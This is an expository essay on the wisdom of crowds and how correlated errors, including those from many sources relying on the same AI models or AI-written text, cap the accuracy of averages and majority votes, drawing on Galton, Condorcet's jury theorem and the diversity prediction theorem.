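# Correlated errors and the limits of crowd wisdom when sources share AI models and AI-written text

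## Why many sources can beat one, and what independence means

The wisdom of crowds is the tendency of a combined answer, such as an average of estimates or the result of a majority vote, to be closer to the truth than most of the individual answers. Forecasters rely on it when they average rival predictions, and AI developers rely on it when they put one question to several models and take the most common reply. A source is anything whose answer is counted, such as a person, a document, a study or an AI model. Combining the answers, called aggregation, works because separate mistakes tend to offset each other. Mistakes with a single origin, such as a faulty textbook or an AI model that thousands of people consult, do not offset each other, so the members of a large crowd that shares them can all agree on a wrong answer.

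### Galton's ox

The best-known data come from a cattle show in Plymouth, where visitors paid sixpence to guess what a fat ox would weigh after slaughter and dressing. The closest guesses won prizes. The statistician Francis Galton set aside thirteen defective or illegible cards and ranked the other 787. *Vox Populi* (Galton, 1907) reported a median, or middle, guess of 1,207 lb and a true weight of 1,198 lb, an error of 0.8 percent. Galton preferred the median on democratic grounds, because a majority of entrants would consider any other figure too high or too low.

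Wallis (2014), in *Revisiting Francis Galton's Forecasting Competition*, went back to the worksheets and found small errors in both numbers. The median was 1,208 lb and the true weight was 1,197 lb. The mean, which Galton published only after a correspondent raised the matter, was also 1,197 lb, so the crowd's average had no error. About half of the individual entrants missed by 35 lb or more, and only one named the exact weight.

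Galton thought the average competitor about as well equipped to judge the ox as an average voter is to judge most political issues. Perry-Coste (1907), in *Not a Vox Populi, but a Vox Expertorum*, objected that the great majority were probably butchers, farmers or other cattle men, whose living depended on such judgments. The objection matters, because averaging cannot supply knowledge that the whole crowd lacks. To see why, split each estimate into parts:

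estimate = truth + shared bias + individual noise

Each source's error on a question is the sum of a shared bias, which is the same for all sources, and individual noise, which differs from one source to the next. Averaging *n* estimates largely cancels the noise. If the noise terms are independent and each has standard deviation σ, their average has standard deviation σ/√*n*. Averaging does not change the shared bias *b*, so the expected squared error of the average is *b*² + σ²/*n*.

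The Plymouth estimates had a standard deviation of about 62 lb. With 787 independent entries, noise alone would leave the mean off by roughly 2 lb, so the perfect result implies that the shared bias was very small on that occasion. It could be larger in another contest. Suppose the organisers had penned the ox beside a runt, and every guess had been 20 lb higher as a result. A typical single entry would then miss by about 65 lb and the average of all 787 by about 20 lb. Adding a million more entries with the same bias would not remove that 20 lb error.

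### Independence given the truth

Two sources have independent errors if, given the truth, learning that one is wrong does not change the probability that the other is wrong. Dietrich and Spiekermann (2013), in *Independent Opinions?*, illustrate why the truth must be held fixed with the example of two competent jurors. A "guilty" vote from the first makes a "guilty" vote from the second more likely, simply because both respond to the defendant's guilt. Their errors are independent only if no correlation remains once guilt or innocence is held fixed. Barnett (2019), in *Belief Dependence*, makes the same point with two students who each answer five in six yes-or-no questions correctly. They must agree on at least two thirds of the questions, however separately they work, and would agree on about 72 percent if their errors were independent, so agreement between good sources is not evidence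 of copying.

Sources that never communicate can still have correlated errors. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) describes assuming otherwise as a tempting mistake. A secret ballot stops one vote from influencing another, but the voters may still have heard the same lying witness, learned the same concepts or sat in the same overheated room. Each of these is a common cause, a factor that influences several sources at once. Dietrich and Spiekermann give the weather as an example. If sunshine makes jurors lenient, then even among cases where the defendant is guilty, one juror's mistaken vote to acquit makes it more likely that the sun was out, and therefore more likely that another juror made the same mistake.

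Barnett gives a starker example. Millions of people judge the sex of a chicken by its strut, a method that is right 90 percent of the time and that, by stipulation, nobody can misapply. One person, Dawn, judges by head movements, which are just as reliable. The millions say a passing bird is male, and Dawn says it is female. An onlooker who knows all this should consider the two answers equally likely, because the millions, even if they have never met, have in effect applied one test once.

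The remedy for correlated reports depends on why they are correlated. *The problem of dependency* (Pilditch, Hahn and Lagnado, 2025) gives the example of two doctors who make the same diagnosis. They may have read the same test results, trained in the same way, or talked to each other. Any of these can produce the same correlation between their reports, but a new blood test would help if they had relied on the same results and do little if they had trained in the same way. The paper also reviews experiments in which lay people failed to notice how redundant reports become when they share evidence, though people seemed to judge shared backgrounds more accurately.

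Disagreement doesn't establish independence either. Diversity, the spread of answers around their own average, was considerable in Plymouth, and it would have been just as large if a shared error had added 20 lb to every guess. Barnett describes a student, Chad, who rolls a die before each question. He copies a classmate's answer if he rolls one to five and writes the opposite if he rolls a six, so the two papers differ on about one question in six. Someone who has already seen the classmate's answer learns from Chad's only whether he rolled a six, which has no bearing on the correct answer.

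### What a copy is worth

Whether sources are independent can greatly change how much their agreement tells us. Suppose a claim has a 10 percent chance of being true, or odds of 1 to 9, and each source is four times as likely to assert it if it is true as if it is false. By Bayes's rule, one assertion multiplies the odds by four, to 4 to 9, or 31 percent. Five independent assertions multiply the odds by four five times, to 1,024 to 9, or 99 percent. If four of the five sources instead copy the first, they would repeat its claim whether or not it was true, so the odds stay at 4 to 9.

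In a middle case, each copier checks the claim first, always repeats it if it is true, and catches it half the time if it is false, independently of the other checkers. Each repetition then doubles the odds that the claim is true.

| Sources asserting the claim | All independent | One original, rest blind copies | One original, rest copied after a check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 31% | 31% | 31% |
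| 2 | 64% | 31% | 47% |
| 3 | 88% | 31% | 64% |
| 4 | 97% | 31% | 78% |
| 5 | 99% | 31% | 88% |

A reader who sees only five matching assertions cannot tell which column applies. The answer lies in how the assertions came about.

### Do numbers of believers add evidence?

Philosophers have argued over the blind-copy column for two decades. Goldman (2001), in *Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?*, asks how a novice should choose between two experts who contradict each other, and whether it helps to count the other experts on each side. Goldman imagines a guru whose followers believe whatever the guru believes. If *X* is the guru and *Y* a follower, the follower's agreement multiplies the odds on a hypothesis *H* by

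P(*Y* believes *H* | *X* believes *H*, and *H* is true) ÷ P(*Y* believes *H* | *X* believes *H*, and *H* is false)

For a slavish follower, both probabilities are 1, so their ratio is 1. Someone who agrees with the guru only 80 percent or 40 percent of the time also adds no evidence if that rate is the same for true and false hypotheses. Goldman calls such a person a "non-discriminating reflector". To add evidence, *Y* must have some chance of catching the guru's errors, either by checking the facts separately, such as with an independent experiment, or by critically examining the guru's reasons. A small group of reliable, independent experts can therefore outweigh a larger group that follows its leaders.

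The philosopher John Pollock suggested to Goldman that a novice could presume experts are independent until there is evidence that they aren't. Goldman rejected this because people in the same field very often take their views from the same third party, even when they haven't influenced each other.

Coady (2007), in *When experts disagree*, replies that Goldman's principle is not true in general and that the formal argument for it rests on an illegitimate assumption. Alves and Posselt, in *Desacordo e deferência a especialistas*, reconstruct the objection with the example of a weather forecaster. Sensible people who repeat the forecast may know nothing about weather and still be good judges of forecasters, so their trust is evidence that the forecaster is reliable. Alexandra (2014), reviewing Coady's later book *What to Believe Now*, finds this persuasive for climate science, where even scientists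 who rely on a few colleagues' results are well placed to know which colleagues to trust.

Coady is right that such deference can count as evidence, but it adds less than a head count suggests. Suppose the source in the calculation above is equally likely to be an expert, who asserts 80 percent of true claims and 5 percent of false ones, or a guesser, who asserts 20 percent of each. On average that gives the ratio of four. Suppose also that a follower who can unfailingly tell experts from guessers, and repeats only experts, repeats the claim. The source must then be an expert, so the ratio becomes 16 and the claim's probability rises from 31 to 64 percent, as it would if a second independent source had asserted it. A second follower with the same ability adds nothing, because the first has already shown that the source is an expert. The first follower does discriminate by Goldman's own formula,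 because once the source has asserted the claim, the chance that the follower repeats it is 80 percent if it is true and 20 percent if it is false.

The followers also have to be good judges. Alexandra rejects Coady's parallel defence of rumours for this reason. People in a group with shared false beliefs will find the same falsehoods plausible and pass them on, so the spread of a rumour within the group does not justify believing it.

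Jennifer Lackey extended the attack in 2013, in an argument that Barnett sets out at length. Lackey distinguishes autonomous dependence, in which the copier assesses the source and watches for signs of error, from mere parroting. Autonomous copiers add support and parrots don't, but Lackey attributes this to the parrots' irrationality, which disqualifies them as the original thinker's equals, and concludes that no special principle about dependence is needed. Barnett answers with the chicken case, in which everyone is rational and equally accurate and no one parrots anyone, yet the millions still count as one. Barnett proposes instead to ask whether an observer could have predicted the second opinion with certainty from the first. If Chad is known to have vetted a classmate and found her reliable, that finding is a reason to trust her answer even if Chad falls ill and never sits the exam,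 so his copying the answer adds no further support.

However, greater independence among experts does not always make their agreement better evidence of truth. Wright (2024), in *The Value of Independence between Experts*, examines a purported proof by Finnur Dellsén that agreement among more autonomous experts is a better sign of truth. The proof assumes that a more dependent and a less dependent group are equally likely to agree on a hypothesis when it is true. Dependent groups agree more often overall, so under this assumption all of their extra agreement must be on false hypotheses. Assuming instead that the two groups are equally likely to agree on a false hypothesis reverses the result. Experts who explain their reasoning to each other become more dependent, but they may also rule out errors that none of them would have caught alone. Wright also observes that ten identical experts who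 decide autonomously resemble one person checking the same evidence ten times.

### Language models as sources

Identical experts, once only a thought experiment, now exist as copies of the same language model. A language model is a program that computes how probable each possible next token (a word or piece of a word) is after a given stretch of text. The computation uses a very large set of adjustable numbers called parameters. Developers train the model on an enormous body of text, much of it from the web, repeatedly adjusting the parameters so that the token that actually came next gets a higher probability. They then train it further on example answers, people's ratings of replies, and tasks with checkable results, such as writing programs that must run. To produce a reply, the software picks a token according to the computed probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats. The pick usually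 involves chance, so the same question can get different replies, much as Chad's die varies his answers. But every copy of the model has the same parameters, so a falsehood that training has made probable is probable in all of them.

Many assistants use retrieval, which means searching for documents for the model to base its answer on. The software turns the user's question into a search query, gets a ranked list of documents from a search engine or private index, and gives the model the question along with passages from the top results. The model then generates its reply from both those passages and its parameters. Retrieval lets an assistant use material newer than its training data, and a good document can correct a false tendency in the parameters. But retrieval can also make errors coincide. Two assistants with unrelated models may receive the same wrong page from the same search engine,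 and five pages on one results list may all be based on a single article.

Few companies train leading models because doing so costs so much. Many others rent access to those companies' models or adapt models whose parameters the developer has published, so a bank's help desk and a homework tutor can run on the same model under different names. Rival developers train their models on much of the same web text, and some models have been trained on another model's output. People also use these models to draft articles, reviews and forum replies, and some of the web pages that retrieval returns are AI-written. Someone who checks a claim with a chatbot, a website and a knowledgeable colleague may therefore have consulted one model three times, even if none of the three copied from another. In the calculation above, five such confirmations could be worth anything from 31 to 99 percent, depending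 on how often the underlying models err together.

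## Majority votes when voters share causes of error

The Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician and philosopher, published the founding result on majority votes in 1785. His jury theorem concerns a group that chooses between two answers, exactly one of which is correct. It assumes that voters are competent, meaning that each has the same probability *p* > 1/2 of being right, and that their errors are independent. If both assumptions hold, a larger group's majority is more likely to be right than a smaller group's, and its chance of error shrinks towards zero as the group grows. Group sizes here are always odd, which rules out ties.

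### Condorcet's theorem

With *n* independent voters, the probability that exactly *k* of them are right is C(*n*, *k*) *p*ᵏ(1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to pick *k* voters out of *n*. The majority is right whenever more than half of the voters are, so

P(majority right) = Σ C(*n*, *k*) *p*ᵏ(1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, summed over *k* from (*n* + 1)/2 to *n*

If nine voters are each right 68 percent of the time, independently of one another, the chance that exactly five are right is 19.2 percent. The chance is 27.2 percent for six, 24.8 percent for seven, 13.2 percent for eight and 3.1 percent for all nine. These add up to 87.5 percent, so the majority is wrong about one time in eight, while a single voter is wrong almost one time in three.

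Adding two voters to a group of 2*m* + 1 shows why size helps. The new voters can change the result only if the group was split by a single vote. The probability that the majority was wrong by one vote and both new voters are right, which corrects the result, is C(2*m* + 1, *m*)(*pq*)ᵐ⁺¹ × *p*, where *q* = 1 − *p*. The probability that the majority was right by one vote and both new voters are wrong, which overturns it, is the same expression with *q* in place of the final *p*. Since *p* is larger than *q*, the new voters are more likely to correct a wrong majority than to overturn a right one.

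The probability that the majority is right approaches 1 by the law of large numbers. The share of right votes has mean *p* and variance *pq*/*n*. By Chebyshev's inequality, the probability that this share is one half or less is at most *pq* ÷ [*n*(*p* − ½)²], which goes to zero as *n* grows.

The predicted accuracy of majority votes rises suspiciously fast as voters are added. Dietrich and Spiekermann (2012), in *Epistemic Democracy with Defensible Premises*, calculate that 100,000 voters who are each right only 51 percent of the time would get the wrong answer in about one of every eight billion majority votes. Real electorates are larger than that, and nobody thinks they are infallible on yes-or-no questions of fact. Dietrich and Spiekermann attribute the implausible prediction to the premise that voters err independently.

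### Nine voters with a common cause

Suppose now that the nine voters rely on shared evidence. On 80 percent of questions the evidence is good, and each voter is right with probability 0.8. On the other 20 percent it misleads, and each voter is right with probability 0.2. The voters do not confer, and each makes separate slips in reading the evidence. A single voter is exactly as accurate as before:

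0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68

Any two voters are both right with probability 0.8 × 0.8² + 0.2 × 0.2² = 0.52. Independent voters would both be right with probability 0.68² = 0.4624. The difference, 0.0576, is the covariance of the two votes. Dividing it by the variance of a single vote, 0.68 × 0.32 = 0.2176, gives a correlation of about 0.26. A correlation of 0 means the votes are independent, and 1 means the two voters are always right or wrong together.

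For the majority, the binomial formula applies separately to each kind of question. Nine voters who are right with probability 0.8 produce a right majority 98.0 percent of the time. If the evidence misleads, the figure is 2.0 percent. The overall accuracy is

0.8 × 0.980 + 0.2 × 0.020 = 0.788

Adding voters moves the 98 percent towards 100 and the 2 percent towards zero, so the total rises towards 80 percent but cannot exceed it.

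| Number of voters | Majority right, independent voters | Majority right, shared evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 68.0% | 68.0% |
| 3 | 75.8% | 73.8% |
| 9 | 87.5% | 78.8% |
| 25 | 97.0% | 79.8% |
| 101 | over 99.9% | 80.0% |

Unanimity adds little assurance. All nine voters are right with probability 0.8 × 0.8⁹ + 0.2 × 0.2⁹, or 10.74 percent, and all nine are wrong with probability 0.8 × 0.2⁹ + 0.2 × 0.8⁹, or 2.68 percent. A unanimous verdict is therefore right 80 percent of the time (10.74 / 13.42), compared with 99.9 percent for independent voters of the same accuracy. With shared evidence, a six-to-three vote is right 79 percent of the time, so having the three dissenters join the majority adds only about one percentage point.

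### Jurors who have the same evidence

The example is a simple case of the general model in Dietrich and List's *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence* (2004), which contrasts two kinds of jury. In one, each juror views the crime scene from a different angle and finds a separate clue, so more jurors find more clues. In the other, all the jurors sit through the same trial, so the defendant's guilt or innocence affects their votes only through the evidence they share.

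Jurors in a trial all see the same evidence, which is a common cause of their votes, so Condorcet's independence premise fails even if they never speak to each other. If ten jurors mistakenly vote to acquit, the evidence was probably misleading, and an eleventh is likely to make the same mistake.

Dietrich and List therefore define a juror's competence as the probability of agreeing with an ideal observer, who does not know the truth but interprets the available evidence as well as anyone could. This probability may be 0.95 when the evidence is clear and 0.55 when it is confusing, but it must stay above one half. If the wind has blown an innocent person's hair to the crime scene and there is no alibi, the ideal observer gets the case wrong, and competent jurors mostly do too.

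As such a jury grows, the probability that its majority matches the ideal observer approaches 100 percent, so its chance of being correct approaches the probability that the evidence is not misleading. Better jurors approach that ceiling sooner but don't raise it. If the nine voters above read the evidence as the ideal observer would 99 percent of the time instead of 80 percent, one of them alone would be right 79 percent of the time, but the ceiling would still be 80 percent. In most earlier models of dependence, where jurors follow an opinion leader or belong to a school of thought, the majority's chance of being correct still approached 100 percent, though more slowly, provided the correlation was not too high.

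The ceiling also limits what a verdict can prove. Let *r* be the probability of guilt before the vote, *e*₁ the probability that the evidence points to guilt if the defendant is guilty, and *e*₀ the probability that it points to innocence if the defendant is innocent. After a unanimous guilty vote by an ever larger jury, the probability of guilt approaches

1 ÷ [1 + ((1 − *r*)/*r*) × ((1 − *e*₀)/*e*₁)]

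If guilt and innocence are equally likely beforehand, and the evidence is right 80 percent of the time whether the defendant is guilty or innocent, the jurors' votes cannot raise the probability of guilt above 80 percent. With a prior probability of guilt of 80 percent, the limit is 94 percent. If a court requires 95 percent to convict, no number of jurors could meet the standard in either case. Dietrich and List remark that even ten million unanimous votes would be insufficient.

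### Two descriptions of one fact

The nine voters' errors are correlated across many questions, even though they are independent on any single question once its evidence is held constant. The correlation arises because the voters' accuracy changes together from question to question. It is 0.8 on 80% of questions and 0.2 on the other 20%, with a mean of 0.68. The variance of that accuracy, 0.8 × 0.12² + 0.2 × 0.48² = 0.0576, equals the covariance found above.

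Condorcet's premises of competence and independence look safer than they are when one is justified across many cases and the other within a single case. Dietrich (2008), in *The Premises of Condorcet's Jury Theorem Are Not Simultaneously Justified*, illustrates this with a panel of judges. Misleading evidence is the exception, so each judge is right more often than not across many cases, which supports the competence premise. The independence premise is instead justified within a single case, where the evidence and discussion are fixed and the judges vote privately. But the judges' votes are correlated across the many cases, and the judges may be incompetent in a single case because its evidence may be misleading.

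The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry describes a fundamental tension between the theorem's assumptions of independence and competence. Independence becomes more plausible as one holds more of the voters' shared circumstances constant. But some combinations of circumstances are misleading, and voters in them are wrong more often than right. Holding fewer circumstances constant makes competence more plausible but independence less so.

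An observer also cannot easily tell whether a question is one that most voters will get right or one that most will get wrong. Dietrich points out that an observer may see the evidence pointing strongly to one answer and correctly predict that nearly everyone will choose it. This shows only that the voters' accuracy on the question is close to 1 or close to 0. The observer would already have to know the right answer to tell which.

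### Large crowds are fallible but better than small ones

Dietrich and Spiekermann keep Condorcet's conclusion that larger groups do better, which seems true, and drop his conclusion that the majority of a very large group is almost certain to be right, which seems false. They assume that votes are independent only given all their common causes, and they replace the competence premise with a weaker one. A voter's accuracy may vary from question to question and may fall below one half, but it must exceed one half by any given amount at least as often as it falls short by that amount. For example, accuracy of 0.8 must be at least as common as accuracy of 0.2. They also assume that all voters are equally accurate on any one question.

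Under these premises the majority's accuracy rises with group size, apart from degenerate cases in which it stays level. It converges to

P(accuracy above ½) + ½ × P(accuracy exactly ½)

The ceiling is the share of questions that voters tend to get right, plus half the share on which they do no better than a coin. The nine voters satisfy the new premise, since their accuracy is 0.8 on four questions out of five and 0.2 on the fifth, so their ceiling is 80 percent. In another case that Dietrich and Spiekermann plot, accuracy is 1 with a probability of 10 percent, 0.8 with 20 percent, 0.6 with 35 percent, 0.4 with 20 percent, 0.2 with 10 percent and 0 with 5 percent. A single voter is then right 57 percent of the time, and the majority of a very large crowd is right 65 percent of the time.

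An example shows why the premise is needed. Suppose that half of the questions put to a government's economic advisers are easy, and each adviser answers them with 99 percent accuracy. The other half are slightly deceptive, and each adviser's accuracy on them is 49 percent. Each adviser is then right 74 percent of the time overall, well above the 50 percent that Condorcet's theorem requires. But because each adviser is slightly more likely to be wrong than right on the deceptive questions, the majority of a large enough group is almost always wrong on them. By the binomial formula, a majority vote of 1,001 advisers would be right about 63 percent of the time overall, and a vote of 10,001 about 51 percent, approaching 50 percent as the group grows.

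Whether voters are more often well informed than misled depends as much on the questions as on the voters. Assuming that they are more often well informed is fair for ordinary economic forecasts, but it would fail for trick questions chosen because people get them wrong.

The repaired theorem also changes the advice on how groups can make better decisions. Under Condorcet's premises, adding voters improves decisions, and discussion beforehand looks risky because it makes votes dependent. The repaired theorem treats discussion as one of the circumstances voters share, and its value depends on whether it turns misleading questions into manageable ones. Economists who compared notes late in 2007, before the recession, might have exposed a bad assumption about the banks, or they might have persuaded each other to accept it. Polling more economists with the same data and theories would have accomplished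 little.

### When a bigger jury does worse

Krishna Ladha, whose papers of the 1990s were among the most systematic early studies of correlated votes, also found that a majority can be at least as reliable as a single voter even when votes are not independent. One of these papers, which Dietrich and Spiekermann generalise, deals with interchangeable voters. Voters are interchangeable if the probability of a pattern of right and wrong votes depends only on how many votes are right, not on who cast them. Bruno de Finetti proved that an unlimited supply of such voters behaves as though chance first picked a level of accuracy for the question and the voters then voted independently at that level. Ladha showed that the majority matches or beats a single voter for several families of distributions of that level, such as single-peaked distributions that are symmetric around a mean above one half.

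Ladha and Sven Berg also studied votes that spread by contagion, according to *Epistemic democracy with correlated voters* (Pivato, 2017). Suppose an urn starts with two balls marked "right" and one marked "wrong". Each voter draws a ball, votes accordingly, and puts it back along with another ball of the same kind, so early votes influence later ones. Each voter has a two-in-three chance of being right, and any two votes have a correlation of 0.25. A majority of nine voters is right 73 percent of the time, which is better than a single voter, but adding more voters can't raise this above 75 percent.

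Setting the urn beside the earlier examples shows how little the pairwise correlation reveals on its own.

| Group | One voter right | Correlation between two votes | Very large majority right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared evidence, good 80% of the time | 68% | 0.26 | 80% |
| Urn with contagion | 67% | 0.25 | 75% |
| Advisers with deceptive questions | 74% | 0.32 | 50% |

The advisers are individually the most accurate voters in the table, but their majority vote is the least accurate. The ceiling on that vote's accuracy depends on how often the advisers' individual accuracy falls below one half, even slightly, which an average correlation does not measure.

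Serguei Kaniovski and Alexander Zaigraev took a different route and asked what happens in small juries if every pair of votes has the same correlation *c* and there is no further dependence among three or more. Kaniovski and Zaigraev (2026), in *Dynamics of jury competence with correlated judgments*, restate their formula. For three jurors it simplifies to

P(majority right) = *p* + *p*(1 − *p*)(2*p* − 1)(1 − 3*c*)

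For competent but fallible jurors, everything before the last bracket is positive, so three jurors beat one only if the correlation is below one third. If three jurors are each right 60 percent of the time and the correlation is 0.4, their majority is right 59 percent of the time. Enlarging a jury can also make it less accurate, even if it still outperforms a single juror. With the same individual accuracy and a correlation of 0.2, the general formula gives a majority accuracy of 61.9 percent for three jurors and 61.3 percent for five.

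Changing the voting rule can remove the effect of correlation, but the new rule can be less accurate than a simple majority. In the same model, the correlation stops mattering if the number of votes required, *k*, satisfies (*k* − 1)/(*n* − 1) = *p*. For eleven jurors who are each right 60 percent of the time, that means requiring seven votes. The right answer then gets seven votes only 53 percent of the time, whatever the correlation. A simple majority is right 64 percent of the time, even with a correlation of 0.1.

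The one-third threshold is specific to this model. For three of the voters with shared evidence, the formula would give 69.6 percent, but the true figure is 73.8 percent because a common cause also creates dependence among triples. Leaving out the dependence among larger sets of jurors also forces the pairwise correlation the model allows to shrink roughly in proportion to 1/*n*. Kaniovski and Zaigraev attribute this shrinkage to treating all jurors as interchangeable, but that cannot be the whole reason, since the voters with shared evidence are interchangeable too and keep their correlation of 0.26 at any size. The formula is therefore suited to committees, as its creators recommend, and is of little use for crowds.

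In their newer work, jurors learn over time, while a growing consensus makes votes more alike and dulls individual judgment. When all the rates of change are equal, juries of three or five end up less accurate than one person learning alone. A jury of seven or more can overtake that person, unless the best attainable accuracy is close to one half or 1. The rates are assumed, not measured, so the threshold of seven may not apply to real committees.

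Adding weaker voters to a strong group can also lower its accuracy, even if all the voters are independent, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry.

### When correlation is harmless, and whether shared models qualify

There is a condition under which correlated voters still approach certainty. The proof of Condorcet's theorem needed only that the share of right votes should settle near its mean. For *n* correlated voters, the variance of that share is

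(average variance)/*n* + ((*n* − 1)/*n*) × (average covariance between two voters)

The left-hand term shrinks to zero as the group grows. If the average covariance does too, the share of right votes settles near its expected value, and a majority of voters who are each better than chance by some fixed margin is almost certain to be right. Ladha proved a result of this kind for yes-or-no votes in 1992, and Pivato extends it to choices among many options, rankings and numerical averages. Negative covariances help because they offset positive ones. The voters with shared evidence don't meet the condition, since their average covariance stays at 0.0576 however many of them there are. In a huge crowd of them, the share of right votes is close to either 80 percent or 20 percent, not to the expected 68 percent.

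Pivato applies the condition to social networks in which only acquaintances have correlated errors. The average covariance approaches zero if the average number of acquaintances grows more slowly than the population, even if a few people are extremely well connected. The condition fails if everyone stays acquainted with a fixed fraction of the population as it grows.

When many sources rely on a few AI models, adding more sources does not bring the average covariance between their errors to zero. Suppose the errors of two sources have covariance *c* if the sources use the same model and zero otherwise. With three equally popular models, each source shares a model with about a third of the others, so the average covariance approaches *c*/3 as the number of sources grows. With unequal shares, it approaches *c* times the sum of the squared shares. For the average to approach zero, the number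 of models would have to keep growing with the number of sources, and no model could keep a fixed share of them. Errors would also have to be nearly uncorrelated between models, which is doubtful for models that were trained on much of the same text.

Vanishing covariance between votes is sufficient, but not necessary, for the majority of a large crowd to be almost certainly right. If a shared model's users were right 90 percent of the time on some questions and 60 percent on the rest, their errors would be correlated, but a large group of them would still almost always produce a correct majority. Sharing a model harms the majority vote only on questions where the model leads most of its users to a wrong answer.

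To see how large that harm could be, suppose each model's users are right with probability 0.8 on 80 percent of questions and 0.2 on the rest, and that different models fail independently. If everyone uses one model, the ceiling is 80 percent, as before. If users are divided equally among three models, a majority vote of a very large crowd is right whenever the users of at least two models are mostly right, which happens 89.6 percent of the time. The ceiling rises to 94.2 percent with five models and 98.0 percent with nine. A crowd of millions is then as reliable as a Condorcet jury with one juror per model. If more than half of the users share one model, the outcome of every large vote depends on that model alone, and the ceiling is 80 percent again no matter how many smaller rivals there are. Correlated failures among competing models would lower the other ceilings.

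Sources can exceed these ceilings if they add evidence of their own. For example, people who use the same assistant could each make a measurement that the assistant's errors could not affect. Asking the assistant the same question again only adds another vote based on the same evidence.

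## Averaged estimates and what diversity adds

Unlike a vote, which is either right or wrong, an estimate can miss by a little or a lot. Statisticians usually square the error, so a guess that is 20 too high has a squared error of 400. For squared errors, an exact formula describes how an average compares with the estimates that went into it.

### The diversity prediction theorem

The social scientist Scott Page, in *Leveraging Diversity*, a set of slides for a talk, calls the formula the diversity prediction theorem. Suppose *n* people estimate a quantity whose true value is θ. Person *i* gives the estimate *s*ᵢ, and the crowd's estimate is the mean, *c*. Each person's error then has two parts:

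*s*ᵢ − θ = (*s*ᵢ − *c*) + (*c* − θ)

Squaring both sides gives

(*s*ᵢ − θ)² = (*s*ᵢ − *c*)² + (*c* − θ)² + 2(*s*ᵢ − *c*)(*c* − θ)

Now average over everyone. Deviations from a mean always add up to zero, so the last term disappears, and the rest rearranges to

(*c* − θ)² = average of (*s*ᵢ − θ)² − average of (*s*ᵢ − *c*)²

The crowd's squared error equals the average individual squared error minus the diversity, or variance, of the estimates. Page applies this to Galton's ox and gets 0.6 = 2,956.0 − 2,955.4. With Wallis's corrected figures, the crowd's error is zero, so the average individual squared error and the diversity must be equal, at roughly 62², or 3,800.

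Diversity can't be negative, so the crowd's squared error never exceeds the average individual's. This guarantee is weaker than it sounds, because a few wild guesses can inflate the average individual error. Reia and Fontanari (2020), in *Wisdom of crowds*, describe an economic forecast in which 85 percent of the 39 forecasters were more accurate than the group's mean, which four outliers had skewed.

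### Three people and one adviser

Suppose the true value is 100 and three people guess 80, 110 and 125. Their mean is 105, so the crowd's squared error is 25. The individual squared errors are 400, 100 and 625, which average 375. The guesses' squared distances from their mean are 625, 25 and 400, which average 350. The crowd's squared error equals the difference between these two averages, 375 − 350 = 25.

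All three then consult the same adviser, who thinks the value is about 110, and revise their guesses to 108, 110 and 112. The person who said 80 now misses by 8 instead of 20, the person who said 125 misses by 12 instead of 25, and the third guess is unchanged. Nobody has become less accurate, yet the crowd's squared error has risen from 25 to 100. The original guesses fell on both sides of the truth, so their errors largely offset each other. The revised guesses are all too high because they share the adviser's mistake.

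| Guesses (true value 100) | Average individual squared error | Diversity | Crowd's squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80, 110, 125 | 375 | 350 | 25 |
| 108, 110, 112 (adviser says 110) | 102.7 | 2.7 | 100 |
| 101, 103, 105 (adviser says 103) | 11.7 | 2.7 | 9 |
| 60, 110, 145 (wilder guesses) | 1,241.7 | 1,216.7 | 25 |

*Metawisdom of the Crowd* (2023) likens this kind of influence to a race between individual accuracy and diversity. The crowd's estimate improves only if the average individual error falls by more than the diversity does. With the adviser who says 110, individual error falls by 272 and diversity by 347, so the crowd's estimate gets worse. An adviser who says 103 reduces diversity by the same amount but lowers individual error by 363, which improves the estimate.

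### Why the theorem does not recommend diversity

Romaniega (2023), in *Fatal Errors and Misuse of Mathematics in the Hong-Page Theorem*, objects to using the theorem to claim that a crowd can be improved by adding diversity while leaving individual error unchanged. Both terms depend on the same estimates, so changing one will generally change the other. In the last row of the table, for example, diversity is more than three times as large as in the top row, but individual error has grown by exactly the same amount, so the crowd's estimate is no more accurate.

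Ability and diversity also affect the crowd's error differently. The crowd's squared error lies between zero and the average individual squared error, so reducing individual error lowers the crowd's worst possible error, and a large enough reduction guarantees an improvement. Increasing diversity offers no such guarantee. Individual error is always at least as large as diversity, so a large enough increase in diversity must raise the crowd's worst possible error. The argument needs only this claim, but Romaniega makes a stronger one, that any increase would do so. A counterexample is replacing three guesses of 110 with 90, 100 and 110 when the true value is 100, which raises diversity from 0 to 67 and lowers individual error from 100 to 67.

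In Romaniega's example, the true value is 0.5, diversity rises from 0.04 to 0.14, and the crowd's squared error grows more than fortyfold. Two guesses of 0.35 and 0.75 that change to 0.45 and 1.2 would produce those numbers. Romaniega was responding to one of Page's lectures, in which Page attributed the madness of crowds to "like-minded individuals who are all incorrect". Like-minded people can go wrong together, as the three with the adviser did, but people who disagree widely can also have a bad average.

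Page is more careful in *The Diversity Bonus*, in a passage that Romaniega also quotes. He warns against simply picking the most diverse group and advises looking for the one whose diversity comes closest to its average error. But the difference between the two is the crowd's error, so his advice amounts to choosing the group whose average estimate is most accurate, and nobody can identify that group without already knowing some of the answers.

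The theorem is also pure algebra. It holds for any list of numbers, even telephone numbers treated as guesses of an ox's weight, so it cannot by itself describe how crowds come to know things. It also depends on squaring the errors. Suppose two people overestimate by 4 and by 16, so that their average is 10 too high. The squared error of their average is 100, while the average of their squared errors is 136. If the penalty is simply the size of the miss, averaging gains nothing, because the mean misses by 10 and the two people also miss by 10 on average. If the penalty is the square root of the miss, which rises more slowly as misses get larger, averaging does harm, because the mean incurs a penalty of 3.16 and a person picked at random incurs 3 on average. The two might still benefit from talking, since one of them could notice why both are too high, but that benefit is unrelated to the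 theorem.

### Diversity and error in real crowds

Data are needed to tell whether more diverse crowds are more accurate in practice. Nobre and Fontanari (2020), in *Prediction diversity and selective attention in the wisdom of crowds*, collected guesses from science and engineering students at the University of São Paulo. For a jar of 636 candies, the guesses of 105 students averaged 531. A group of 139 students guessed the length of a paper strip and the number of pages in a book. Their guesses averaged 22.0 cm for the strip, which was 22.4 cm long, but only 561 pages for the book, which had 784.

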